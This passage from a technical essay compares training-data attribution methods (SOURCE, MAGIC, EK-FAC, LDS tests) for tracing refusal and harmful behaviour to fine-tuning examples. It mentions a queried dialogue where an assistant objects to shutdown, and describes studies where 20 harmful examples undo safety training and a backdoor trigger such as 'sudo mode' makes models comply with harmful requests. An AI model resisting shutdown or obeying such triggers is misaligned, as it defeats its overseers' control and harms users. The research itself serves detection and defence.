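SOURCE and the influence function with damping 1.54 still differ slightly, because SOURCE averages the refusal gradient over the run, while the influence function uses only the final gradient.

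A real network has many curvatures, and no single λ matches F(σ) at all of them. The next table compares the factors that multiply the gradient, with τ fixed at 0.5.

| Curvature σ | Undamped, 1/σ | Damping 1.54 | Limited training, F(σ) | Damping that would match F(σ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.645 | 0.499 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.610 | 0.488 | 1.95 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.394 | 0.393 | 1.54 |
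| 10 | 0.1 | 0.087 | 0.099 | 0.07 |

Damping of 1.54 gives a multiplier that is 29% too large in the flattest direction and 13% too small in the steepest, which are small errors next to the undamped factor of 100. Setting λ = 1/τ gives a multiplier that is never more than about 23% below F(σ) for any positive curvature. Choosing λ without regard to training time causes far more error than using the same λ in every direction.

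With Adam-type optimizers, the damping that matches the training run differs from weight to weight, so adding a single constant to the diagonal is a rougher approximation than it is with plain gradient descent.

### Testing SOURCE against retraining

Bae, Lin and colleagues retrained networks on 100 random halves of each training set, at least five times per half, and compared the measured effects with the estimates. The rank correlations below are for a small network on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), using scores from one trained model or averaged over ten.

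| Method | One model | Ten models |
|---|---|---|
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| SOURCE, faster version | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Influence functions with EK-FAC | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| HYDRA, which unrolls with the curvature set to zero | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The low score for HYDRA suggests that the curvature term in (15) matters in practice as well as in theory.

This network had trained for 20 epochs. SOURCE outperformed influence functions by a larger margin on networks stopped after three epochs of training on partly corrupted data. The gap was also wide for linear models after a few epochs, and it narrowed with further training. Because linear models have no competing minima, this is the clearest evidence that incomplete convergence causes the gap.

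However, the comparison is not entirely fair to influence functions, because their damping was only 10⁻⁸, which allows enormous multipliers in flat directions. SOURCE caps these multipliers based on the training time. Some of SOURCE's advantage might disappear if influence functions used a damping of λ = 1/τ, which the main comparison did not include.

SOURCE can also handle training in stages. Bae, Lin and colleagues trained networks on one dataset and then another, and estimated how the first dataset affected the final model. For a chat model, the first stage could be SFT and the second preference training. Equation (16) multiplies the effect of a refusal example by the matrix P for preference training, so an effect in a direction where τσ = 3 would shrink to 5% of its size, but one in a flat direction would barely shrink. Influence functions have no comparable way to separate the stages.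 Reinforcement learning remains hard for both methods because its training data are not fixed.

SOURCE needs several checkpoints from the training run, the learning rates, the number of steps and, for Adam-type optimizers, the scaling of each weight's step. With C checkpoints, it takes about C times as much computation as influence functions, and C was between three and six in the experiments. The faster version averages the weights within each segment, which reduces the multiple from C to the number of segments.

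Two of SOURCE's approximations may be unreliable for language models. With AdamW, SOURCE computes the matrix exponentials from only the diagonal of the curvature. It also uses the Gauss-Newton matrix, which has no negative eigenvalues, so in (16) the effects of earlier changes can shrink or persist but never grow. If fine-tuning runs diverge as fast as Schioppa and colleagues' BERT runs did, SOURCE will not capture that divergence. The largest model in the tests was GPT-2, with about 120 million parameters.

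### Exact derivatives of a single run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) removes most of these approximations by computing the unrolled derivative exactly. It fixes the model's initial parameters, the order of the data and every other source of randomness, so the final model depends only on how much weight each training example gets. It then works backwards through the run, adding up each example's contribution at each step.

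Storing every intermediate model would take too much memory, so the algorithm saves a few checkpoints and rebuilds each model it needs by repeating the updates from the last checkpoint before it. *GUILD* (2026) explains this procedure in an application to imitation learning. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) used the same technique on models with up to two billion parameters.

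In one test, Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B with LoRA on instruction data and removed random 1% subsets. The test losses predicted by MAGIC had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the actual losses, while EK-FAC influence functions and another standard method, TRAK, did no better than chance. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.96 for MAGIC and about 0.25 for the earlier methods. Unlike the other methods, MAGIC also predicted the sizes of the changes well. Its predictions became less accurate as the share of data removed rose towards 20%.

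Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, repeated the test with 300 retrained models per setting.

| Model | Removing 1% | Removing 5% |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| 92-million-parameter language model, fine-tuned on short stories | 0.995 | 0.996 |

The language model was fine-tuned from pretrained weights on only 2,048 examples. Fine-tuning of this kind may be closer to linear than training from scratch, which would help anyone studying post-training.

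Schioppa and colleagues left open whether a derivative taken along the whole run can remain accurate to the end, and these results show that it can for at least some runs. The run must be smooth, meaning that a small change in the data weights does not greatly change the derivative. Ilyas and Engstrom say that many standard training recipes are not smooth, and that no method that adds up scores for individual examples will predict well for those recipes. They can often make a recipe smooth by adjusting it, or by treating the weights after a few hundred steps as the starting point. Fine-tuning already starts from a trained model. If a developer must change the recipe to make it smooth, the estimates apply to the changed recipe rather than the original.

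MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, for each behaviour. Chen and colleagues note that one backward pass can handle any weighted sum of measurements, so the total log-probability of refusals across a thousand harmful prompts needs only one pass. Scoring each prompt separately would need a thousand passes, and their approximations that use fewer are much less accurate. With 100 passes for 500 test examples, the best correlation was 0.45 for the ResNet and 0.55 for the language model.

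These tests removed an example by setting its weight to zero and leaving it in its batch, so every other example appeared at the same step as before. If a developer instead deletes refusals from a file and trains again, the batches will contain different mixes of examples. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* warns that such shifts can lead even a run with a fixed random seed to a very different end point. To predict the average rerun, Ilyas and Engstrom suggest averaging MAGIC's predictions over several seeds, which multiplies the computation again.

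### Where an exact derivative still fails

Every test of MAGIC described above removed a small random sample. Deleting all the refusals removes nearly all the data that teaches one behaviour, and the derivative at full weight may be of little use for predicting the effect.

Unrolling can greatly underestimate the effect of removing data. If a model is trained on the single preference pair from earlier until θ = 10, rerunning training without that pair would change θ by −10, but unrolling predicts a change of only −1.0.

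The reason is that the pair has far more weight than it needs. With half the weight, the same training time would bring θ to 9.3, and with 1% it would still bring θ to 5.4. Almost all of the drop happens as the last of the weight is removed, so a slope measured at full weight can't capture it.

A safety dataset full of near-identical refusals could behave the same way. Unrolling corrects for early stopping but not for redundancy. A developer could detect the problem by retraining with the refusals at half weight and at zero weight, and checking whether removing them entirely has twice the effect of halving their weight.

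### Predicting a range of models

Even with a perfect derivative, one run is only a sample of what the training recipe might produce. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* examines how removing data shifts the whole distribution of trained models. The average can miss part of that shift. In a small regression problem, removing the example that changed the distribution most hardly moved the average prediction but made predictions vary much more between runs. Removing certain safety examples could likewise leave the average refusal rate steady while an occasional run produced a model that complied far too often.

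The method estimates the new distribution by training several models, computing the unrolled derivative for each, and shifting each model accordingly. It assumes that these local shifts predict the retrained distribution well.

The same work shows when influence functions can replace unrolling. If (15) converges, u stops changing from step to step. This requires Hu = g_S, so u = H⁻¹g_S, which is the classical estimate. The proof does not require convexity, but the weights must approach a local minimum, and the learning rates must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite. The removed example's gradient must also have no component in flat directions, where the effect would otherwise keep growing. At a saddle point, the unrolled derivative can diverge.

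By (17), the effect in a direction of curvature σ reaches 95% of its limit once τσ is about 3. This happens early in fine-tuning for steep directions and may never happen for flat ones. In a test on a regression task, predicting the strength of concrete, the correlation between unrolling and influence functions rose to about 0.9 late in training. That supports the theorem, but the network was small and had plenty of time to converge.

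A second theorem derives influence functions without following the training run, by modeling the final weights as a random draw from a Boltzmann distribution with density proportional to exp(−β(R(θ) + εL(z, θ))). Weights with lower loss are more probable, and a larger β concentrates the distribution around the minima. As β grows, shifting every model drawn from the distribution by the influence estimate becomes the best way to approximate the effect of a small change in the data, up to second-order terms.

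For any β, differentiating the average of a behaviour f under this distribution gives

(18) dE[f]/dε = −β Cov(f, L(z, θ))

An example therefore affects refusals if its loss and the refusal measure vary together across plausible models. Formula (18) does not use a Hessian or require any single model to be at a stationary point. When the loss is quadratic and f changes linearly, the covariance of the weights is H⁻¹/β and (18) reduces to the influence formula (6).

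Bayesian influence functions, which Kreer, Wu and colleagues proposed in 2025, estimate such a covariance near a trained model. The method takes noisy gradient steps from the final weights, with a penalty for moving too far from them, and records the training losses and the behaviour along the way. It requires the final weights and the training data but no checkpoints from the run. In place of stationarity, it assumes that the samples represent the distribution around the model.

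A leftover gradient still affects the result. In the one-weight example, with a penalty of 1.54, the samples drift from θ = −2.03 to an average of −0.84 because the training loss still pulls them towards its minimum. The refusal gradient is weaker there, and the estimate is −0.43 instead of the damped influence function's −0.47. Like the PBRF, this estimate describes the neighbourhood of the finished model, and only the penalty accounts for the length of training.

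### One simulated step on refusal data

*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) uses the shortest possible run, a single gradient step. It starts with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a finished chat model, and simulates one step on each of 200 fine-tuning examples to see how one more step on that example would change refusals. Half of the examples are refusals of harmful requests, and half are helpful answers to harmless ones. The method doesn't require the model to have converged, and it needs no record of the original training.

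They use a linear regression as a simplified model of refusal. It predicts the log-probability of the words "I can't" from 75 features found by a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the language model's internal activity into features that tend to respond to recognisable kinds of text. After each simulated step, they estimate how the regression's coefficients would change. A coefficient can change because the features respond differently to the same prompts, or because the language model becomes more or less likely to refuse them. These changes give a more detailed picture than a single influence score, and show when a training example mainly affects features it was not meant to affect.

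The regression captures only part of the model's behaviour. On a mix of harmful and harmless prompts, it predicted refusals with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common outcome. On a balanced set of harmful prompts, it beat that baseline by more, scoring 63.9% against 50%. Habibi and colleagues therefore treat the coefficients as clues to the direction of an effect. They also added "I can't provide this." to the start of every refusal in the training examples. Since the target is the probability of "I can't", some of the measured influence may reflect that wording more than a general tendency to refuse.

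Retraining without the examples the method flagged raised accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points over fine-tuning on the full set. So the scores can help choose data, even though taking a single step at the end of training is very different from rerunning the training.

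## Influence functions on models of up to 52 billion parameters

Before 2023, the largest models anyone had applied influence functions to were image models with about 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues applied them to four pretrained language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters, looking for the training sequences that made a given completion more likely.

One query was a dialogue in which an assistant objects to being shut down. For the smallest model, the most influential training sequences shared words with the query but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest model, they included a scene from a novel in which a lonely computer asks its crew to stay, and a story about a man dying of thirst in a desert. Influence was spread over many sequences. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence,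 depending on the query.

None of these models had been through post-training. Grosse and colleagues therefore say their results explain why a model could give a response before fine-tuning, not why the finished assistant gives it over others. They expect fine-tuned models to be harder to analyse, because the fine-tuning data leaves most of the weights undetermined. The final weights then depend heavily on the optimizer and on what the model learned in pretraining, and influence functions don't model the optimizer's effect.

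Other groups have since applied the method to reasoning, factual recall and grammar. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) computed influence scores on four GPUs for a larger model, a Qwen model with 110 billion parameters, but they tested speed and memory, not accuracy. Much of this work relies on EK-FAC, the curvature approximation that Grosse and colleagues brought to influence functions.

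### How EK-FAC works

EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) approximates the Gauss-Newton matrix G in a form that a computer can store and invert. It uses the fact that G equals the average of ddᵀ over many next tokens sampled from the language model's own predictions, where d is the gradient of a sampled token's log-probability. The tokens must come from the model because using the real next tokens gives a different matrix.

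The first approximation treats each layer separately and sets all the curvature between layers to zero. Consider one layer, with input vector a, and now let d be the gradient with respect to the layer's outputs only. For a single token, the gradient of the layer's weights is the outer product daᵀ, so the layer's block of G is

(19) G_ℓ = E[aaᵀ ⊗ ddᵀ]

where E is an average over tokens and ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of the left-hand matrix by the whole of the right-hand one. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so this block has 1.6 × 10¹³ entries.

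The next approximation, called K-FAC, treats a and d as independent and averages them separately:

(20) G_ℓ ≈ A ⊗ S, where A = E[aaᵀ] and S = E[ddᵀ]

In the example, A and S have 17 million entries in total. The inverse of A ⊗ S is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹, so the computer only has to invert two fairly small matrices. To apply the inverse to a gradient, it arranges the gradient as a matrix V with the same shape as the layer's weights and computes S⁻¹VA⁻¹.

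Inputs and output gradients aren't independent. Suppose a layer has a single weight, and its input a and output gradient d are both 2 on half of the tokens and 0 on the rest. The true curvature is the average of (ad)², which is 8. K-FAC multiplies the average of a² by the average of d² and gets 4.

EK-FAC corrects this kind of error. It keeps the eigenvectors of A ⊗ S, which are the directions along which K-FAC measures curvature, but replaces the eigenvalues:

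(21) G_ℓ ≈ (Q_A ⊗ Q_S) Λ (Q_A ⊗ Q_S)ᵀ

Here Q_A and Q_S contain the eigenvectors of A and S. Each entry of the diagonal matrix Λ is the average squared component of the sampled gradients along one of the combined directions. In the single-weight example, EK-FAC gives the correct value of 8. In this form, damping only adds λ to every entry of Λ.

Each step leaves something out.

| Step | What it leaves out |
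|---|---|
| Separate layers | Curvature that links different layers |
| Kronecker factors | Dependence between a layer's inputs and its output gradients, and between tokens in the same sequence |
| Corrected eigenvalues | Curvature that links the chosen directions, which are still those of K-FAC |
| MLP weights only | Influence through the attention layers, embeddings and normalisation layers |
| Two blocks per factor, for the 52-billion-parameter model | Links between the two halves of each factor |

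The last two rows are choices Grosse and colleagues made to simplify the computation or save memory. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also restricts EK-FAC to MLP layers, while Vary and colleagues include the attention layers. Even a perfect Gauss-Newton matrix would treat the network's outputs as linear in its weights. Grosse and colleagues note that it therefore can't capture learning that requires several weight matrices to change together.

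*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* sets the damping term λ in each layer to a tenth of the average entry of Λ. The damping therefore scales with the curvature, but it isn't adjusted for the length of training, which matters a great deal when training stops early.

With EK-FAC, most of the remaining computation is spent on gradients for the training sequences. Computing them for a whole pretraining corpus would take about as much computation as pretraining. Grosse and colleagues searched only part of the corpus, usually at least 10 million sequences, and reused each gradient for many queries. Fine-tuning sets are much smaller, so a developer can often score every example.

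### What the comparison with the PBRF tested

Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against the PBRF, the local change to the finished model that influence functions approximate. For each network, they chose a behaviour to measure, estimated the influence of 500 training examples on it, and computed the Pearson correlation between the estimates and the PBRF. For the small networks, they averaged the results over ten repetitions.

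The small networks were multilayer perceptrons, trained on two regression datasets and on MNIST and FashionMNIST, and a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. The comparison included only one language model, the one with 810 million parameters, and averaged its results over five queries. It did not include the three larger models, the largest of which has 52 billion parameters.

Grosse and colleagues compared EK-FAC with LiSSA, a slower iterative method that works directly with the Gauss-Newton matrix without splitting it by layer, and with a plain dot product of gradients, which ignores curvature. EK-FAC correlated with the PBRF about as well as LiSSA did, and both did better than the dot product on every task. Their paper plots these correlations but doesn't state the values in the text.

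The match with LiSSA suggests that EK-FAC's shortcuts did little harm in these tests, even though they discard much of the curvature. The result for the language model is less certain than those for the small networks. Computing the PBRF means solving an optimisation problem, and Grosse and colleagues could not be confident of solving it accurately for a large model, so they approximated the solution with many steps of the Adam optimizer.

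Comparing influence estimates with the PBRF tests how accurately they were calculated, but not whether a model retrained without some of its data would behave as predicted. Grosse and colleagues chose the PBRF over retraining because retraining would have been prohibitively expensive and because they didn't consider it a close match to what influence functions approximate.

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports that EK-FAC performed poorly on Pythia-2.8B, and that repeating the computation with the same settings sometimes gave different results. But the evidence was an informal look at the top-ranked examples for one query, drawn from only 400 candidates.

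### Retraining on random subsets

The usual test against retraining is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). As Vary and colleagues define it, the procedure has four steps.

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, commonly half of the examples each.
2. Train a model on each subset several times with different random seeds, and average the behaviour of interest over the seeds.
3. Predict the behaviour for each subset by adding up the influence scores of the examples in it.
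4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the predicted and measured values across subsets, and average it over many test queries.

A score of 1 means the method ranks the subsets perfectly, and a score near 0 means its ranking is no better than chance.

By formula (8), noise between runs lowers the score of even a perfect method, and the averaging in the second step reduces this noise. Five seeds per subset is common. Researchers often also average the influence scores over several trained models to reduce noise in the predictions.

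Vary and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on 400 subsets with 20 seeds each, or 8,000 runs. That much retraining is practical for a model with 124 million parameters but not for one with 52 billion.

The LDS compares only rankings, so overstating every training example's influence by the same factor, such as the 2.3 in the one-weight example, would not lower the score.

### Recent scores on language models

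Scores for EK-FAC on fine-tuned language models are moderate. Vary and colleagues obtained 0.46 for GPT-2 on WikiText-2, averaging the influence scores over ten models. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a software library for data attribution, compared several methods on the same kind of task with 400 retrained models. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-0.5B on four instruction datasets, including SafeRLHF, which labels each response as safe or unsafe.

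| Test | Method | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million), WikiText-2, Vary and colleagues | EK-FAC, ten models | 0.46 |
| GPT-2, WikiText, Quirke and colleagues | MAGIC | 0.98 |
| | SOURCE | 0.39 |
| | EK-FAC | 0.26 |
| | TrackStar | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, SafeRLHF, Sun and colleagues | AirRep | 0.46 |
| | LoGra | 0.27 |
| | Text embeddings | 0.27 |
| | Word matching (TF-IDF) | 0.25 |
| | TracIn | 0.11 |

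TrackStar and LoGra are influence functions that compress gradients to save storage. The two EK-FAC scores for GPT-2 differ partly because the training settings differed, and averaging over ten models probably also contributed to the difference.

By formula (8), MAGIC could not have scored 0.98 if retraining had been as noisy as Vary and colleagues found for GPT-2, unless each subset had many retraining runs. The retraining runs probably shared most of their random choices. MAGIC predicts what one particular run would have done, which is easier for it than predicting the average over seeds.

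On SafeRLHF, the dataset most relevant to refusal data, text embeddings did as well as LoGra. These embeddings measure how similar two passages are without using the model's gradients. They scored no more than 0.02 on the other three datasets, so SafeRLHF seems unusual in how well text similarity alone predicts the effects of training. LoGra may have been detecting little more than that similarity there.

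AirRep, the best method on SafeRLHF, uses a small text encoder rather than an influence function. Sun and colleagues trained the encoder to predict the results of retraining, using about 10,000 fine-tuned models as training data. They did not train it on any of the four test datasets. AirRep also gives some examples in a group more weight than others, because Sun and colleagues argue that adding up individual scores misses interactions within the group.

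For larger models, Liu and colleagues used a test that needs fewer runs. They trained each model for one epoch on 512 short WikiText-2 passages, then replayed the run 50 times, removing a different passage each time and keeping all other sources of randomness fixed. The table gives Spearman correlations between predicted and measured changes in loss. These correlations are not LDS values.

| Method | GPT-2 (124 million) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | OLMo-3-7B |
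|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, using a sample of the gradient entries | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| EK-FAC | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| SOURCE | 0.77 | 0.28 | – |
| TrackStar | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| MAGIC | 0.83 | – | – |

The dashes mark tests that exceeded the available memory or disk space. AdamW-influence follows the training run as unrolling does, including the optimizer's internal state, and beat EK-FAC on all three models. SOURCE also follows the run, but more crudely, and did worse than EK-FAC on the Qwen model.

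The runs lasted only 16 updates, so the models could not converge on the new data. Like the *LoRIF* result for GPT-2, EK-FAC's score of 0.40 on a seven-billion-parameter model suggests that influence estimates can be useful without convergence. But such a short run, with a small learning rate, is also unusually favourable to any linear estimate. EK-FAC was less accurate on OLMo than on GPT-2, which may be due to size, but the models also come from different families.

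### Why random subsets say little about removing every refusal

If a fine-tuning set of 100,000 examples includes 1,000 refusals, a random half contains about 500 of them, and 95% of random halves contain between 469 and 531. The LDS therefore does not test a model trained on few or no refusals.

Suppose a measure of refusal depends on the number k of refusals in the training data as 1 − e^(−k/100), which rises quickly over the first few hundred refusals and then levels off. An influence function computed on the full dataset would give every refusal the same tiny positive score, so it would rank the random halves perfectly, for an LDS of 1. It would also predict that removing all 1,000 refusals lowers the measure by 0.0005, when the true drop is almost 1.

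The two tests are also sensitive to different errors. If every refusal's score is too low by the same amount δ, the resulting error varies by only about 16δ across random halves, because the number of refusals hardly varies. Removing all the refusals gives an error of 1,000δ. If all 100,000 scores instead have unrelated errors of typical size σ, the total error varies by about 158σ across random halves but is only about 32σ for the refusals. Similar examples are likely to share errors, and one source of shared error is the curvature lost when the group is removed.

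In one case study, Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on text related to biosecurity and used MAGIC to find the 10% of tokens that most improved its answers on a biosecurity test. Retraining without those tokens raised the test loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. Scores can evidently identify data whose joint removal matters, but this experiment didn't check whether they predict the size of the effect.

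Repetition makes the relevant examples harder to find, and a refusal set teaches much the same lesson hundreds or thousands of times. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on 50 invented facts and varied the number of documents that taught each one. They then measured the share of a fact's documents that EK-FAC placed at the top of its ranking. The share fell from 0.70 with one document per fact to 0.45 with 50.

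Part of the reason is the factor of 1 − p in the cross-entropy gradient, which gives well-learned tokens almost no weight in a document's score. Yu and colleagues replaced the loss with one based on log-odds, which removes this factor, and kept only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one setting with gradient dot products, these two changes together raised the share from 0.01 to 1.00. The new score no longer estimates the effect of changing an example's weight in the training loss, so it is better suited to finding examples than to predicting the result of a rerun. On a separate benchmark, though, the log-odds loss also improved the results of removing the top-ranked documents and retraining.

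*Under the Influence* comes closer to removing a whole category. It trained GPT-2-type models from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contain a particular grammatical construction. It then tested whether influence scores for the full model ranked the removed sentences highly. With K-FAC, which did best on grammar, removed sentences made up about 30% to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences, depending on the construction.

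The method was most reliable at finding removed sentences such as "There are few cars." Yet removing those sentences made a large difference only to models trained on much less data. The method was less reliable for sentences with words such as "anymore" and "ever", but removing them cut the largest model's accuracy from 86% to 54%. How reliably the method finds a category of sentences is therefore a poor guide to how much the model depends on them. One possible explanation is that the filter missed some sentences of the first kind.

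Many of the other top-ranked sentences were indirectly relevant. For "the boy hurt himself", they included sentences like "the boy hurt his knee", which show the same agreement without the reflexive pronoun. Cautious answers and safety warnings elsewhere in the fine-tuning data could support refusals in a similar way, and a rerun without the refusals would still include those answers and warnings.

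## Tracing harmful behaviour to fine-tuning examples

To find which training examples caused a fine-tuned model's harmful answers, developers can rank the examples by their influence on those answers and inspect the top of the list. Researchers usually grade such a ranking by whether examples already labelled harmful come first. This tests how well the ranking detects harmful examples, but not whether the scores predict what would happen if developers removed those examples and reran the training.

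### Twenty harmful examples among benign ones

Li and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, with LoRA. They combined 20 harmful requests and compliant answers with 20, 60 or 230 benign instruction examples. The 20 harmful examples were enough to undo the models' safety training. After fine-tuning on a mix with 230 benign examples, Llama-2 complied with 90.5% of held-out harmful requests, compared with 0.24% before fine-tuning and 0.48% after fine-tuning on benign examples alone.

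They then ranked the training examples by their influence on harmful test responses. They estimated influence with LiSSA, with a plain dot product of gradients, and with DataInf, which averages the inverse curvatures of individual examples instead of inverting their average curvature. As a baseline, they used representation similarity, the cosine similarity between the model's final-layer activations at the last token of each text. Accuracy is how often the top-ranked example was harmful, and coverage is the share of the top 20 that were harmful. All figures are percentages, and the last row gives the expected result of a random ranking.

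| Method | Llama-2 accuracy, 20 benign | Llama-2 accuracy, 60 benign | Llama-2 accuracy, 230 benign | Llama-2 coverage, 230 benign | Mistral accuracy, 230 benign | Mistral coverage, 230 benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 95.0 | 29.2 | 0.1 | 13.4 | 21.2 | 10.7 |
| LiSSA | 95.0 | 40.8 | 0.3 | 14.3 | 21.2 | 10.8 |
| DataInf | 92.5 | 52.5 | 7.3 | 13.6 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| Representation similarity | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.7 | 51.3 | 96.0 | 16.1 |
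| Random ranking | 50 | 25 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The influence methods failed at this task in the most diluted mix. An accuracy of 0.1% is far below the 8% expected from guessing, yet coverage on the same data was slightly better than guessing. The most likely reason is that one or two benign examples had huge scores for almost every query. Dot products tend to be higher for examples with large gradients, whatever their content. In the one case that the paper prints in full, LiSSA and the dot product both traced instructions for insider trading to an explanation of linear regression.

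Representation similarity also looks weaker on coverage. On Mistral, it nearly always ranked a harmful example first, but only about three of its top 20 examples were harmful.

### Damping and gradient matching

Li and colleagues suggest three reasons for the failure. One is that damping swamps the curvature. They expect the Hessian of a LoRA-tuned model to have low rank, meaning that the loss is flat in nearly all directions, and they expand the damped inverse as

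(22) (H + λI)⁻¹ = (1/λ)(I − H/λ + H²/λ² − …)

Keeping only the leading term gives I/λ, which reduces the influence score to a gradient dot product.

However, the series converges only if every curvature is smaller than λ, and low rank doesn't ensure that. With λ = 0.1, the true multiplier in a direction of curvature 10 is 0.099, whereas I/λ gives 10. Low rank would make I/λ accurate for a random vector, which lies almost entirely in flat directions. But training gradients probably have large components in the curved directions, because the Gauss-Newton matrix is an average over gradients of much the same kind.

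The paper's illustration uses simulated random matrices, not the curvature of the fine-tuned models. Li and colleagues say they set the damping, λ, to a tenth of the average curvature, as Grosse and colleagues did. If only 1% of directions had curvature, the curvature in those directions would average 1,000 times λ. Under this rule, low rank makes the damping too small to outweigh the curvature in those directions.

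The results are mixed. LiSSA and the dot product had the same accuracy on Mistral in all three mixes, as the explanation predicts. But LiSSA starts from the plain gradient and ran for only ten iterations, so it may not have moved far from its starting point. In the mix with 60 benign examples, DataInf was more accurate than the dot product on Llama-2 (52.5% against 29.2%) and less accurate on Mistral (7.5% against 35.0%), so the curvature was evidently still affecting DataInf's scores.

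Damping could explain why the methods resemble each other, but not why they fail, because gradient matching finds harmful examples well in some other datasets.

### Scores that change between checkpoints

The second explanation is that the models may not have converged. Li and colleagues computed scores at checkpoints throughout fine-tuning and found that the accuracy of DataInf and the dot product was poor and unstable, while representation similarity did well at every checkpoint. The weights kept moving away from their starting values after the training and validation losses had settled.

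This shows that the choice of checkpoint matters, but a leftover gradient may not have caused the errors. Li and colleagues did not measure the gradient, and weights can keep drifting in flat directions even when it is close to zero. By Koh and Liang's argument, a leftover gradient near a minimum would also not necessarily scramble a ranking.

Too much training could also produce unstable scores. The models were trained on the mixed datasets for up to 50 epochs, although early stopping may have ended some runs sooner. An example that the model has almost memorised has a tiny gradient, so late in training the ranking may depend mostly on which examples the model still fits poorly. Scaling every gradient to the same length, or adding up scores from several checkpoints, would have helped separate this problem from non-convergence.

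### Equal distances in different directions

Li and colleagues call the third explanation the most fundamental. They argue that influence functions estimate changes in weights, which need not match changes in behaviour. As evidence, they compare the original Llama-2 model with the versions fine-tuned on benign, harmful and mixed data.

| Models compared | Distance between weights | Difference in attack success (percentage points) |
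|---|---|---|
| Original and benign | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Original and harmful | 0.13 | 90.71 |
| Original and mixed | 0.11 | 90.24 |
| Benign and harmful | 0.18 | 90.47 |
| Benign and mixed | 0.16 | 90.00 |
| Harmful and mixed | 0.16 | 0.47 |

Benign and harmful fine-tuning moved the weights equally far, but only the harmful data changed the model's safety. So distance is useless as a measure of lost safety, at least here. The directions, however, were almost perpendicular. Both movements started at the same point, had length 0.13 and ended 0.18 apart, so the angle between them was about 88 degrees.

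The influence formula takes direction into account, because it multiplies the estimated shift in weights by the gradient of the behaviour, ∇f. A shift perpendicular to ∇f has no first-order effect on the behaviour, however large the shift is. The table is therefore consistent with a perfectly working influence function.

The comparison between the harmful and mixed models gives the argument more support. These models behaved almost identically, yet their movements were about 83 degrees apart, so very different changes in weights can have the same effect on safety. This is still consistent with the formula, because two movements of length 0.13 can share a component of 0.03 in the one direction that affects safety and still be 87 degrees apart. However, the formula can't account for curvature in the behaviour itself. Attack success went from near zero to 90% over these distances, and a linear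 approximation at either end could miss most of that change.

### Detecting a category and predicting a removal

Li and colleagues counted an influence method as correct when it ranked harmful examples first. Those examples clearly mattered as a group, since the models fine-tuned with and without harmful data differ by 90 percentage points in attack success. That comparison is a rough removal experiment, but the paper reports only the rankings. A direct test of influence functions would add up the scores of the 20 harmful examples and check whether the total predicts a large drop in the likelihood of harmful responses if they were removed.

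A ranking can correctly order examples by the effect of removing each one and still fail the detection test. Suppose a measure of harmfulness equals 1 − e^(−k/2) + 0.001b, where k is the number of harmful examples and b is the number of benign ones. Benign examples contribute a little because they teach the model to answer in numbered steps, as the harmful answers do.

| Examples removed | Drop in the measure |
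|---|---|
| One harmful | 0.00003 |
| One benign | 0.001 |
| Twenty harmful | 1.0 |
| Twenty benign | 0.02 |

The data contain 20 harmful examples, so any one of them is nearly redundant. A perfect estimate of the effect of removing each example on its own would rank all 230 benign examples above all the harmful ones, giving an accuracy of zero. A developer who used that ranking to clean the data would delete benign examples instead of harmful ones.

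Nothing shows that this happened in the experiment, but the paper's insider-trading example suggests it might have. DataInf's top match for the step-by-step instructions on insider trading was a benign answer about recycling paper, also written as a numbered list. Only retraining without that answer could show whether it made the harmful response more likely.

The labels are even more debatable in a backdoor test from the same paper, in which trigger phrases such as "sudo mode" made the model comply with harmful requests. With five triggers, the influence methods were 26% to 43% accurate on Llama-2, compared with 100% for representation similarity. But the test counted only examples with the same trigger as correct. A harmful answer that follows another trigger also teaches the model to comply, so it could well be influential.

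Li and colleagues tested some of the rankings by fine-tuning models on the examples that each method selected for three harmless tasks. The examples chosen by representation similarity produced better models on emotion labelling and sentence transformation, and all the methods did about equally well on arithmetic. This is good evidence that influence functions selected worse data for two of the tasks. For harmful data, Li and colleagues ranked the examples but did not train models on them.

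### Detection in larger datasets

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) mixes fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 ordinary chat examples. One version also adds refusals of harmful requests, as a developer would. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every unsafe example ranks above all the others and about 0.01 for a random ranking. The table gives averages over three unsafe datasets.

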